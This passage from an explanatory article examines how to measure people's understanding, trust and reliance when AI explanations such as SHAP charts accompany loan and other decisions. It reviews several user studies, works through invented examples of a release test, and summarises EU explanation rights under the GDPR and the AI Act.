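| With charts | 5 | 4 | 3 | −1 | +1 |
| Without charts | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | +1 |

Both groups think they have improved by one point, so the adjusted ratings give no sign that the charts helped. The plain ratings suggest they did harm. Random assignment can't settle which ratings are right, because only one group saw the charts, and they may have changed that group's standard. Testing whether the officers can predict the model's outputs could settle it.

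Researchers can also make the standard less likely to shift. Chromik and colleagues did this by describing what people at levels 1, 4 and 7 of their scale know. Another method, called anchoring vignettes in survey research, is to have everyone rate imaginary people too. For example, the officers might rate a colleague who knows which inputs matter most but not how they interact. If officers with charts rate this colleague lower than officers without charts do, they are probably judging themselves by a stricter standard too.

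### Ratings of empty explanations

A good measure of understanding should score explanations that teach people something higher than ones that don't. Researchers can check this with empty, or placebic, explanations. The idea comes from 1970s experiments by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people accepted an empty reason for a request as long as the inconvenience was small.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people in three equal groups to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming their state pension. Everyone saw the right answer after each of ten practice cases. One group saw only the answer. Another also got a placebic explanation, such as that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual. The third also got what the researchers call an actionable explanation, such as that this person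 will live long and should therefore file later to get larger monthly payments.

Participants then worked through ten new cases without explanations. Those who had read actionable explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for the group given no explanations. The actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group (p = 0.0025). Its advantage over the no-explanation group was not significant on this measure (p = 0.07), but it was significant when measured by the bonuses people earned for accuracy (p = 0.04).

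People were about equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were actionable or placebic. The researchers could rule out a difference of more than half a point between the average ratings on a seven-point scale, but only narrowly (p = 0.048). They conclude that satisfaction ratings can't show whether an explanation has helped anyone understand.

That is true of this rating, but the rating is weaker evidence about stated understanding than it seems. Two of its three statements were about enjoying the agent or working with it, and an agent can be pleasant without being useful. The rating closest to stated understanding included statements such as "The agent's explanations helped me understand the scenarios better." The actionable explanations scored about 0.3 standard deviations better on it. This difference was not significant (p = 0.09), but with 63 people in each group,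 the experiment had only about a 40% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Shymanski and colleagues could not establish either a difference or equivalence on this rating. The gap in test error was about 0.6 standard deviations, so the test probably separated the two explanations better than the ratings did.

People who made smaller errors also gave the explanations higher ratings for helping them understand, with a correlation of −0.32 between error and rating. This may not show that people can judge their own understanding. They filled in the questionnaire after a test that showed them the right answer and their bonus after every case, so they may have been reporting how well they had done.

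Shymanski and colleagues summarise other experiments with placebic explanations, and the results are mixed. Eiband and colleagues found that a placebic explanation raised trust in a system for recommending healthy choices as much as a real one did. Liu found that placebic explanations raised trust only when people thought a human had written them. In the study closest to feature attribution, Nourani and colleagues showed people a model's image classifications with either meaningful or meaningless heat maps, and the two groups differed significantly in confidence. So people sometimes notice that an explanation is empty, perhaps more easily when they can compare a highlighted patch with the image under it.

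For a loan model, a placebic chart might list the inputs without any bars. Loan officers who already know the inputs from the application form would learn nothing from it. Random bars would be a worse choice because they would mislead people about the model, and a real explanation could do better than a misleading one without being any better than an empty one.

### Ratings and real decisions

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* compared people's ratings with the quality of their decisions. People judged from photographs whether the fat content of meals was above a certain percentage. Of the 102 people in the analysis, 65 saw an AI's recommendations with inductive explanations in one half of the task and deductive explanations in the other. The inductive explanations showed four photographs of similar meals, and the deductive ones listed the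 ingredients the AI had recognised.

People felt that they understood the AI about equally well whether its explanations used photographs or lists of ingredients (p = 0.51). They trusted it more with the lists, rating their trust at 3.68 out of 5 compared with 3.44 for the photographs, and 63% preferred the lists overall. But when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 63% of the time with photographs and only 48% with lists. A designer who relied on the ratings would have chosen the lists, even though people corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes with them. The researchers repeated the experiment with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

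In another version of the experiment, 183 people had to predict the AI's answer instead of judging the meal. They trusted the AI more with the photograph explanations, the reverse of the result when people judged the meal, and predicted its answers equally well with both kinds of explanation (64%). This prediction task, called forward simulation, therefore missed a difference that affected decisions. Tests of whether people can predict a model's answers are better evidence of understanding than ratings are, but they don't replace measuring what people do with its advice.

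In the interviews, one participant found the photographs easier to understand than the lists, but thought the lists seemed more trustworthy. The participant complained that with the lists "you can see what it's detecting but not why". This comes close to the claim that people can understand less and trust more, but it is one person comparing two explanations, neither of which was a feature attribution.

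The comparison between recommendations with and without explanations provides weaker evidence than the published p-values suggest. The figures reported for stated understanding imply that the analysis treated each person's 24 ratings as if they came from 24 different people. Repeated ratings make each person's average more precise, but they don't increase the number of people, and only 19 people saw recommendations without explanations. If people's average ratings had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the rise of 0.17 in stated understanding would give a p-value of about 0.35, not the published 0.009. By the same rough check, the rise of 0.39 in trust would still be significant (p = 0.04).

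Other evidence supports the use of ratings. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, showed 252 people counterfactual explanations of a model's loan refusals. Some people saw single values that would have led to approval, such as an income of exactly $1,000. Others saw ranges, such as an income between $1,000 and $1,500. The ranges raised stated understanding, confidence and scores on twelve test questions. People who rated their own understanding higher also tended to score higher on the test.

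Some of the link between stated and measured understanding may exist because the ranges raised both, rather than because people knew how well they understood. But a company that used the ratings to choose between the two displays would have chosen correctly. VanNostrand and colleagues expected people to judge their own understanding more accurately with counterfactuals than with feature importance, and their result fits that. A counterfactual shows what would change the outcome, so people may be less likely to imagine that they know more than it tells them. Attribution charts don't show this, so ratings of them probably deserve less confidence.

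### Two answers from the same survey

Researchers often ask about understanding and trust in the same questionnaire and find that the ratings are correlated. This is weak evidence that one causes the other, because many other factors can raise or lower both ratings. For example, some people tend to agree with any statement, and others may give higher ratings because they like the interface or are in a good mood. Psychologists call this distortion shared-method bias.

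In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated explanations in 30 scenarios for trust, understandability, fairness, completeness and other qualities. Scenarios rated highly on one quality were mostly rated highly on the others. Some explanations may have been better in every way, but people may also have formed a general impression and used it to answer all the questions.

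A simple model shows how large the distortion can be. Let $u$ be a person's real feeling of understanding, $t$ her real trust, and $m$ whatever raises or lowers both of her answers. Her ratings are $U = u + m$ and $T = t + m$. If $u$, $t$ and $m$ are unrelated, the correlation between the ratings is

$$\text{corr}(U, T) = \frac{\text{var}(m)}{\sqrt{(\text{var}(u) + \text{var}(m))(\text{var}(t) + \text{var}(m))}}$$

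If $u$ and $t$ each have a variance of 1 and $m$ has a variance of 0.5, this gives a correlation of 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. The signature experiment found a correlation of 0.36 between clarity and trust, which is about what this model produces with no link between real understanding and real trust. The bias can also make a negative correlation appear positive. If real understanding and real trust had a covariance of −0.2, the ratings would have a correlation of 0.3/1.5, or 0.20.

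Mediation analysis doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an attractive new chart raises $m$ by 0.3 points and changes nothing else. Both ratings go up by 0.3. Within each group, people who rate their understanding one point higher also rate their trust a third of a point higher, because of $m$. Multiplying 0.3 by a third gives an estimate that 0.1 points of the rise in trust came through understanding. In a large sample this estimate would be statistically significant, even though understanding contributed nothing to the rise.

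Random assignment shows that the chart raised both ratings, but not that officers trusted the model more because they felt they understood it, since researchers didn't assign that feeling at random. The influence could run the other way, because an officer who trusts a model may feel less need to question how well she understands it. Researchers could get better evidence by changing understanding separately, for example by teaching half the officers how the model combines its inputs while everyone keeps the same screen. Measuring reliance from officers' decisions also helps, because a habit of agreeing with survey statements can't directly affect those decisions.

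### Checking confidence against answers

When people rate how well they understand a model, there is no right answer to check their rating against. Researchers can instead ask how sure they are that the model will approve a particular applicant, then check what the model does. Hoffman and colleagues recommend that people who predict an AI's output also rate their confidence and explain their prediction. Someone who is 80% confident in each of many predictions is well calibrated if 80% of them are right.

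Suppose the officer predicts whether the model will approve each of ten applicants. She is equally confident about every answer, and takes a similar test after a month with the charts:

| | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the charts | 80% | 5 of 10 | 30 points | 0.34 |
| After the charts | 60% | 6 of 10 | 0 points | 0.24 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between her confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

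$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and someone who guesses and always reports 50% confidence gets 0.25. The officer's confidence fell by 20 points while her predictions improved slightly and her judgement of them improved a lot. A survey that asked only how sure she felt would have recorded this as a loss. (Ten questions are far too few to establish it for one person, so a researcher would average over many officers.)

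Researchers should check whether people are more confident when they are right, as well as whether they are well calibrated overall. An officer who is 60% confident in every prediction and right 60% of the time is well calibrated, but her confidence doesn't separate her good predictions from her bad ones. Results also depend on which cases are tested. Jalali and colleagues found that people understood SHAP explanations significantly less well for cases close to the model's decision boundary, where a small change would flip the prediction. Testing only such cases would make almost anybody look overconfident, while leaving them out would make people's judgment look better than it is.

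### A sounder procedure

A loan company that wanted to know whether SHAP bars lower its officers' sense of understanding while raising trust or reliance could proceed like this:

1. Before collecting any data, choose one main question about understanding and decide whether it is about a single decision or the whole model. Describe the levels of the scale by what a person at each level knows. Ask separately whether officers feel able to use the model.
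2. Let all the officers work with the bare risk scores for a while, then have them rate their understanding and trust. Half of them should skip these first ratings, in case answering the questions changes how people think about the model.
3. Assign officers at random to continue with the score alone, the score with SHAP bars, or the score with a placebic list of inputs. Give every group the same files and the same amount of time.
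4. Measure reliance on files where the right decision is known and the model is sometimes wrong. Officers should decide first, then see the model's advice and decide again.
5. Ask about understanding and trust again, using separate questions in random order. Include an imaginary colleague for officers to rate, and ask them to look back at their earlier understanding.
6. Test the officers on new applicants without charts, near to and far from the decision boundary, and have them state their confidence in each prediction.
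7. Ask them to rate their understanding once more before they see their results, and again afterwards.

Researchers should leave interviews until after the task, because talking during it may change people's preferences. In a think-aloud version of the meal experiment, eight of 11 people preferred the photographs, although most people in the silent version had preferred the lists. Talking about the explanations apparently made people study them more closely.

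The ratings in step 5 are the ones to compare between groups, because by step 7 the test has changed everyone's idea of what understanding the model involves. If officers with SHAP bars rate their understanding lower in step 5 than officers with the score alone, and either trust the model more or follow it more often, the pattern holds, at least for stated understanding. Their ratings of the imaginary colleague would show whether they had become stricter in judging understanding, and the test would show whether they had become worse at predicting the model.

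## What this means for designing transparency features

Suppose the loan company runs that experiment and finds that SHAP bars lower its officers' ratings of their own understanding. Those ratings aren't enough to decide whether to keep the bars, because a transparency feature can serve several purposes, and a display that suits one may be useless for another.

### What the feature is for

If officers use the bars to catch the model's mistakes, the bars succeed when officers reject more of its wrong advice without rejecting more of its right advice. An officer who overrules a wrong score because one bar looks absurd has got what she needed from the chart, even if she doesn't understand the rest of the model. Testing how well people understand the model is an imperfect substitute for measuring this, as the experiments on the fat content of meals showed.

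A refused applicant wants to know whether the company used wrong information about her or refused her for a reason she can dispute. To test whether an explanation helps with this, the company could show people sample refusals, some with planted errors such as a missed payment that never happened, and count how many errors they find. It should also count how many sound refusals they challenge, since an explanation that leads everyone to appeal is not much help. Experiments on attributions have mostly tested people who use a model's advice, not people affected by the resulting decisions.

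If the aim is to teach staff or auditors how the model works, the right measure is a test of their understanding. They should also know in which cases they can't predict the model's output.

The company may also just want its officers to accept a model it has paid for. Stated trust and reliance are poor measures of success here, because the persuasive explanations that Sadeghi and colleagues attached to random predictions scored very well on both. A better standard is whether the feature raises acceptance of a good model more than acceptance of a bad one. The company could check this on old files by giving some officers a deliberately weakened model. If the bars raise acceptance equally in both groups, they are persuading officers regardless of the model's quality.

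These aims can conflict. A chart with five bars is easy to accept, but it can't help an applicant contest a refusal that depended on a sixth input the chart leaves out.

### When a lower rating is good news

How well people say they understand the model is worth recording, because a change in it gives the designer a reason to look harder at the other results. However, stated understanding does not measure success for any of these aims.

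A fall in people's feeling of understanding is welcome if their test scores hold steady or rise and they have given up a false belief, such as the idea that they can subtract an input's bar to find the risk without that input.

A fall in people's feeling of understanding is a warning if their test scores also drop, or if scores stay the same but people take longer, report more frustration or stop opening the explanation. Even when the fall corrects an illusion of understanding, it can harm a refused applicant, because someone who no longer feels sure she understands a decision may not contest it when it is wrong.

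### Conversations and dashboards

In an experiment with 306 people, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, compared several ways of presenting the same explanations. Participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, saw advice from a model that was right about seven of them, and could then change their answers. One group saw only the advice. The others could explore five kinds of explanation, including SHAP, through one of these interfaces:

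- a dashboard with a tab for each kind
- a scripted chatbot with a menu of questions
- the same chatbot, steered towards the three facts that the person had named as most important
- a free conversation with an assistant built on the language model GPT-4

| What people saw | Wrong first answers changed to match right advice | Right first answers kept against wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
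| Advice only | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chatbot | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Steered chatbot | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 assistant | 48% | 11% | 63% |

People again felt better informed while deferring too much. All four interfaces made people much more likely to abandon a right answer for wrong advice, and the effect was significantly worse with the GPT-4 assistant than with the dashboard. Final accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.059). People with the dashboard or a scripted chatbot rated the model as more understandable and predictable than people who saw only the advice did, but general trust did not change significantly.

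He and colleagues say in their abstract that conversation gave users a better understanding than the dashboard did. Their tests don't support this, since they showed no significant difference in understanding between the dashboard and the scripted chatbots. Users of the GPT-4 assistant scored worse on what they call objective understanding, but that measure compares the facts that influenced a person's own decision with the facts that SHAP ranked highest, so someone who understood the model perfectly and disagreed with it would get a low score.

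The overreliance result also calls for some caution. People had to open at least two explanations per applicant, so it doesn't estimate the effect of SHAP alone. Each person saw only three pieces of wrong advice, and the GPT-4 group was a follow-up outside the preregistered plan.

The scripted chatbot had the highest average accuracy, and its users were the only ones who accepted significantly more right advice than people without explanations. With a more accurate model, that benefit might outweigh the overreliance. But people using the scripted chatbot took 52 minutes on average, compared with 34 for the dashboard and 22 for the advice alone, so the dashboard looks like the better default for a loan officer with many applications to review. A refused applicant, who has one decision to understand and may not know what to ask, has more use for a menu of questions.

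### Letting users control the explanation

Giving people more control over an explanation can make them feel worse without teaching them anything. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026), Kölmel, Becker and colleagues gave 64 students half an hour to work out a model whose inputs were labelled only with letters. The explanations were counterfactuals, not attributions. One group got them with fixed settings, another got them with settings the software varied at random, and the third used sliders to choose which inputs the counterfactuals should change or leave alone.

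The three groups scored almost the same on a test about the model, at 7.7, 7.7 and 7.4 out of 10. But people rated their own understanding at 4.27 out of 7 with fixed settings, 3.52 with random settings and 3.05 with sliders. People with sliders were also the most frustrated.

Kölmel and colleagues suggest that the group with fixed settings had an illusion of explanatory depth. That is hard to reconcile with the group's test scores, which were as good as any other group's. The sliders may instead have led people to underrate what they had learned. The wording of the question may partly explain the result, because participants were asked about "the application's algorithm", and those with sliders also had to figure out a second piece of software, which produced the counterfactuals.

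On either reading, designers should worry about this kind of fall, because people worked harder and felt less sure with no visible benefit. But the groups were small, and the published figures are compatible with sliders lowering test scores by more than a point or raising them by about half a point.

Despite this result, other kinds of control could still help. The sliders changed how the software searched for explanations, which few people want to do. In the university admissions experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who could interact with the algorithm scored better. A loan officer would probably get more from a button that removes the missed payment and runs the model again, because she wants to know whether that payment affected the decision.

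Designers can also show a short overview and let people open the details. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) recommends this, based on interviews with 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff about explanations of a patient's risk. Most preferred SHAP for its graphics, and they found simple rules too superficial. The study recorded these preferences but did not test what the clinicians understood. This design also has the drawback that many people will never open the details.

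### Written reasons from a language model

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered each one, and half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with links to sources, or with both.

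| What came with the answer | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

(Bare wrong answers did better than bare right ones because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, as a designer would want. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw sources alone, but they also missed some right answers that an explanation would have persuaded them to accept. By these figures, adding an explanation to the sources improves overall accuracy only if the assistant is right more than about 57% of the time. Current language models are probably right far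 more often than that on such questions, so the case for leaving explanations out is strongest where even a rare mistake would have serious consequences.

The sources worked even though 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who didn't, though the clickers may have been more careful to begin with. The sources were real and mostly accurate, whereas links to irrelevant pages could make a wrong answer seem more credible.

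Polishing an explanation's text may make people more likely to accept a wrong answer, because it can remove contradictions. Three of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and people agreed with those answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, but it makes sense that a contradiction helps people notice an error.

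Written reasons can also make people feel they understand a model, even when the reasons aren't about the model. Kim and colleagues distinguish reasons for believing an answer from an account of how the model reached it. In their smaller study of 16 people using ChatGPT, nine took its reasons as an at least partly faithful account of how it had worked. Similarly, a language model asked to explain a loan refusal could write a sensible paragraph about missed payments that has little to do with how the scoring model reached its decision.

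There is still a good case for text, because members of the public in the cancer-risk experiment by Rago and colleagues identified the most important factor far more often from sentences than from charts. The loan company should generate its sentences from the attributions, check them against the numbers, and link each one to the relevant document in the applicant's file. The link would at least let an officer discover that the missed payment was a clerical error.

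### Making people think first

Designers can also ask people to commit to an answer or a reason before seeing the explanation. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cited by He et al., such "cognitive forcing" made people engage more thoughtfully with explanations and reduced overreliance.

Thinking first may be necessary, but their own experiment shows that it isn't enough. Everyone in it decided first and named the three facts that had mattered most, yet people with explanations still gave up most of their right answers when the model was wrong. Steering the chatbot towards those three facts was meant to make people compare their reasoning with the model's, but it did not significantly change trust or appropriate reliance.

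Asking for a reason also takes time on every file, and an officer who has to type one forty times a day will soon do it without thinking. Someone who has committed to an answer may also defend it against better advice. The company could limit both problems by asking for a reason only when the officer and the model disagree. The prompt could then be about the disagreement, for example "Which fact in the file would make this score wrong?" This wording is a guess and would need its own test.

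### Stating what the explanation can't show

Xuan and colleagues found that most people draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. Designers could add a warning under the SHAP chart: "These bars do not show what the score would be without the missed payment." This idea has some indirect support, since Chiang and Yin, according to He and colleagues, reduced overreliance with a tutorial on an AI system's limitations. But that tutorial explained when the system fails, not what an explanation leaves out, and people had to work through it. People who skim the chart will miss a warning under it.

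A warning under every chart also doesn't help the officer decide which charts to doubt. The software could do better by checking each bar. It would remove the missed payment, run the model again and compare the change in risk with the bar. For the applicant with both risk factors, the bar shows +15, but removing the missed payment lowers the risk by 40 points. When the gap is that large, the screen should show the 40-point drop instead of the warning.

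### Short self-tests

The company could ask each officer to predict the model's scores for three applicants a week and then show her the actual scores. In an online experiment by Chromik and colleagues, seeing the correct answers made most people lower their ratings of how well they understood the model. Haas and colleagues describe a heart-failure warning system whose designers plan to give cardiologists a self-assessment before they start using it, but Haas and colleagues didn't test the self-assessment's effect.

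A quiz can show a loan officer that she doesn't understand the model, but her response is unpredictable. She might decide that the model is erratic and ignore good advice, or that it is cleverer than she is and stop checking it. The quiz should therefore also reveal how each loan turned out, so that she learns where the model goes wrong as well as what it predicts. Only the officer should see her results, because if managers see them too, officers will prepare for the quiz instead of learning from it.

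### A release test

Suppose the company has now tried the SHAP bars on old files where the right decision, approve or refuse, is known. It assigned officers at random to see the score alone or the score with bars, and got these invented results:

| | Score only | Score with bars |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 80% | 88% |
| Wrong advice followed | 35% | 46% |
| Stated understanding (out of 7) | 4.9 | 4.6 |
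| Test of predicting the model | 52% | 61% |

With only two options, an officer decides correctly when she follows right advice or rejects wrong advice. If the model is right a share $p$ of the time, and officers follow a share $a$ of its right advice and $b$ of its wrong advice, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

The bars raise people's accuracy by 8 points when the model's advice is right and lower it by 11 points when the advice is wrong. With the bars, accuracy rises from 76.3% to 79.5% if the model is right 75% of the time, but falls from 72.5% to 71% if it is right half the time. If $p$ is the share of advice that is right, the gains and losses cancel when $8p = 11(1-p)$, so the bars improve accuracy overall only when the model is right more than about 58% of the time.

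The lower rating is no reason to drop the bars. Officers predict the model's output better than before, so they have probably lost some false confidence. The company could test this by checking how sure they were of each prediction. The fall might also be noise. If ratings vary between officers by about 1.3 points, the company would need roughly 300 officers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3.

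The reliance figures matter more. If the company wanted the bars to help officers catch errors, they have failed, because officers now follow more wrong advice. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates people's ability to tell right advice from wrong from their general readiness to say yes. It measures the ability as

$$d' = z(a) - z(b)$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. This gives 1.23 without the bars and 1.28 with them, so the ability has hardly changed. Had it not changed at all, a rise from 80% to 88% in following right advice would have come with a rise from 35% to 48% in following wrong advice. The bars have mostly made officers readier to agree. Haas and colleagues cite a similar result with radiologists, who were more accurate with heat maps but overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes.

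Even so, if the model is right 75% of the time, the officers get about three more files right in every hundred. The company might get the same improvement by telling them how accurate the model is, so it should test that too.

The bars would still do more harm than good if following wrong advice were more than 2.2 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. The gain may also differ between groups. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants are self-employed, and the model is right about only half of them but 81% of the others. If officers follow its advice at the same rates for both groups, the bars would lead to about 36 more right decisions among the others and 3 fewer among the self-employed.

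A sensible designer would release the bars for the 800, because they improve decisions there and officers learn something about the model from them. She would hide them from officers for self-employed applicants until the model improves. She would not describe them to anyone as a safeguard against the model's errors.

### What European law requires

Whatever the officers see, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles applicants in the EU to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. Having a person sign off the decision doesn't always avoid this duty. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to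 data subjects*.

The main ruling on what the explanation must contain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not. A firm that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

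Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in DATUREX's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision. *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), from the trade association Leaseurope, notes that AI that assesses people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk.

It is less clear when applicants can use this right. The Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 still stands, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), does not list Article 86 among the parts it postpones, but it does postpone until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk. Article 86 therefore seems to be in force already, while the high-risk category it depends on is not. The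 GDPR right doesn't depend on any of these dates.

The GDPR right to an explanation exists so that people can contest a decision, which means the explanation has to describe what the company really did. Making people feel well informed would not be enough. In the Austrian case, the information the woman received suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the actual assessment had led to her refusal. She could have found that information clear and still been unable to challenge the real reasons. High ratings could therefore help a company show that its explanation is easy to follow, but they wouldn't show that it is true.

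A SHAP chart alone might not be enough either, because its bars don't show how different data would have changed the result. The explanation would be more likely to be enough if the loan company added a sentence: "Without the missed payment, the model would have put your risk at 10% instead of 50%."
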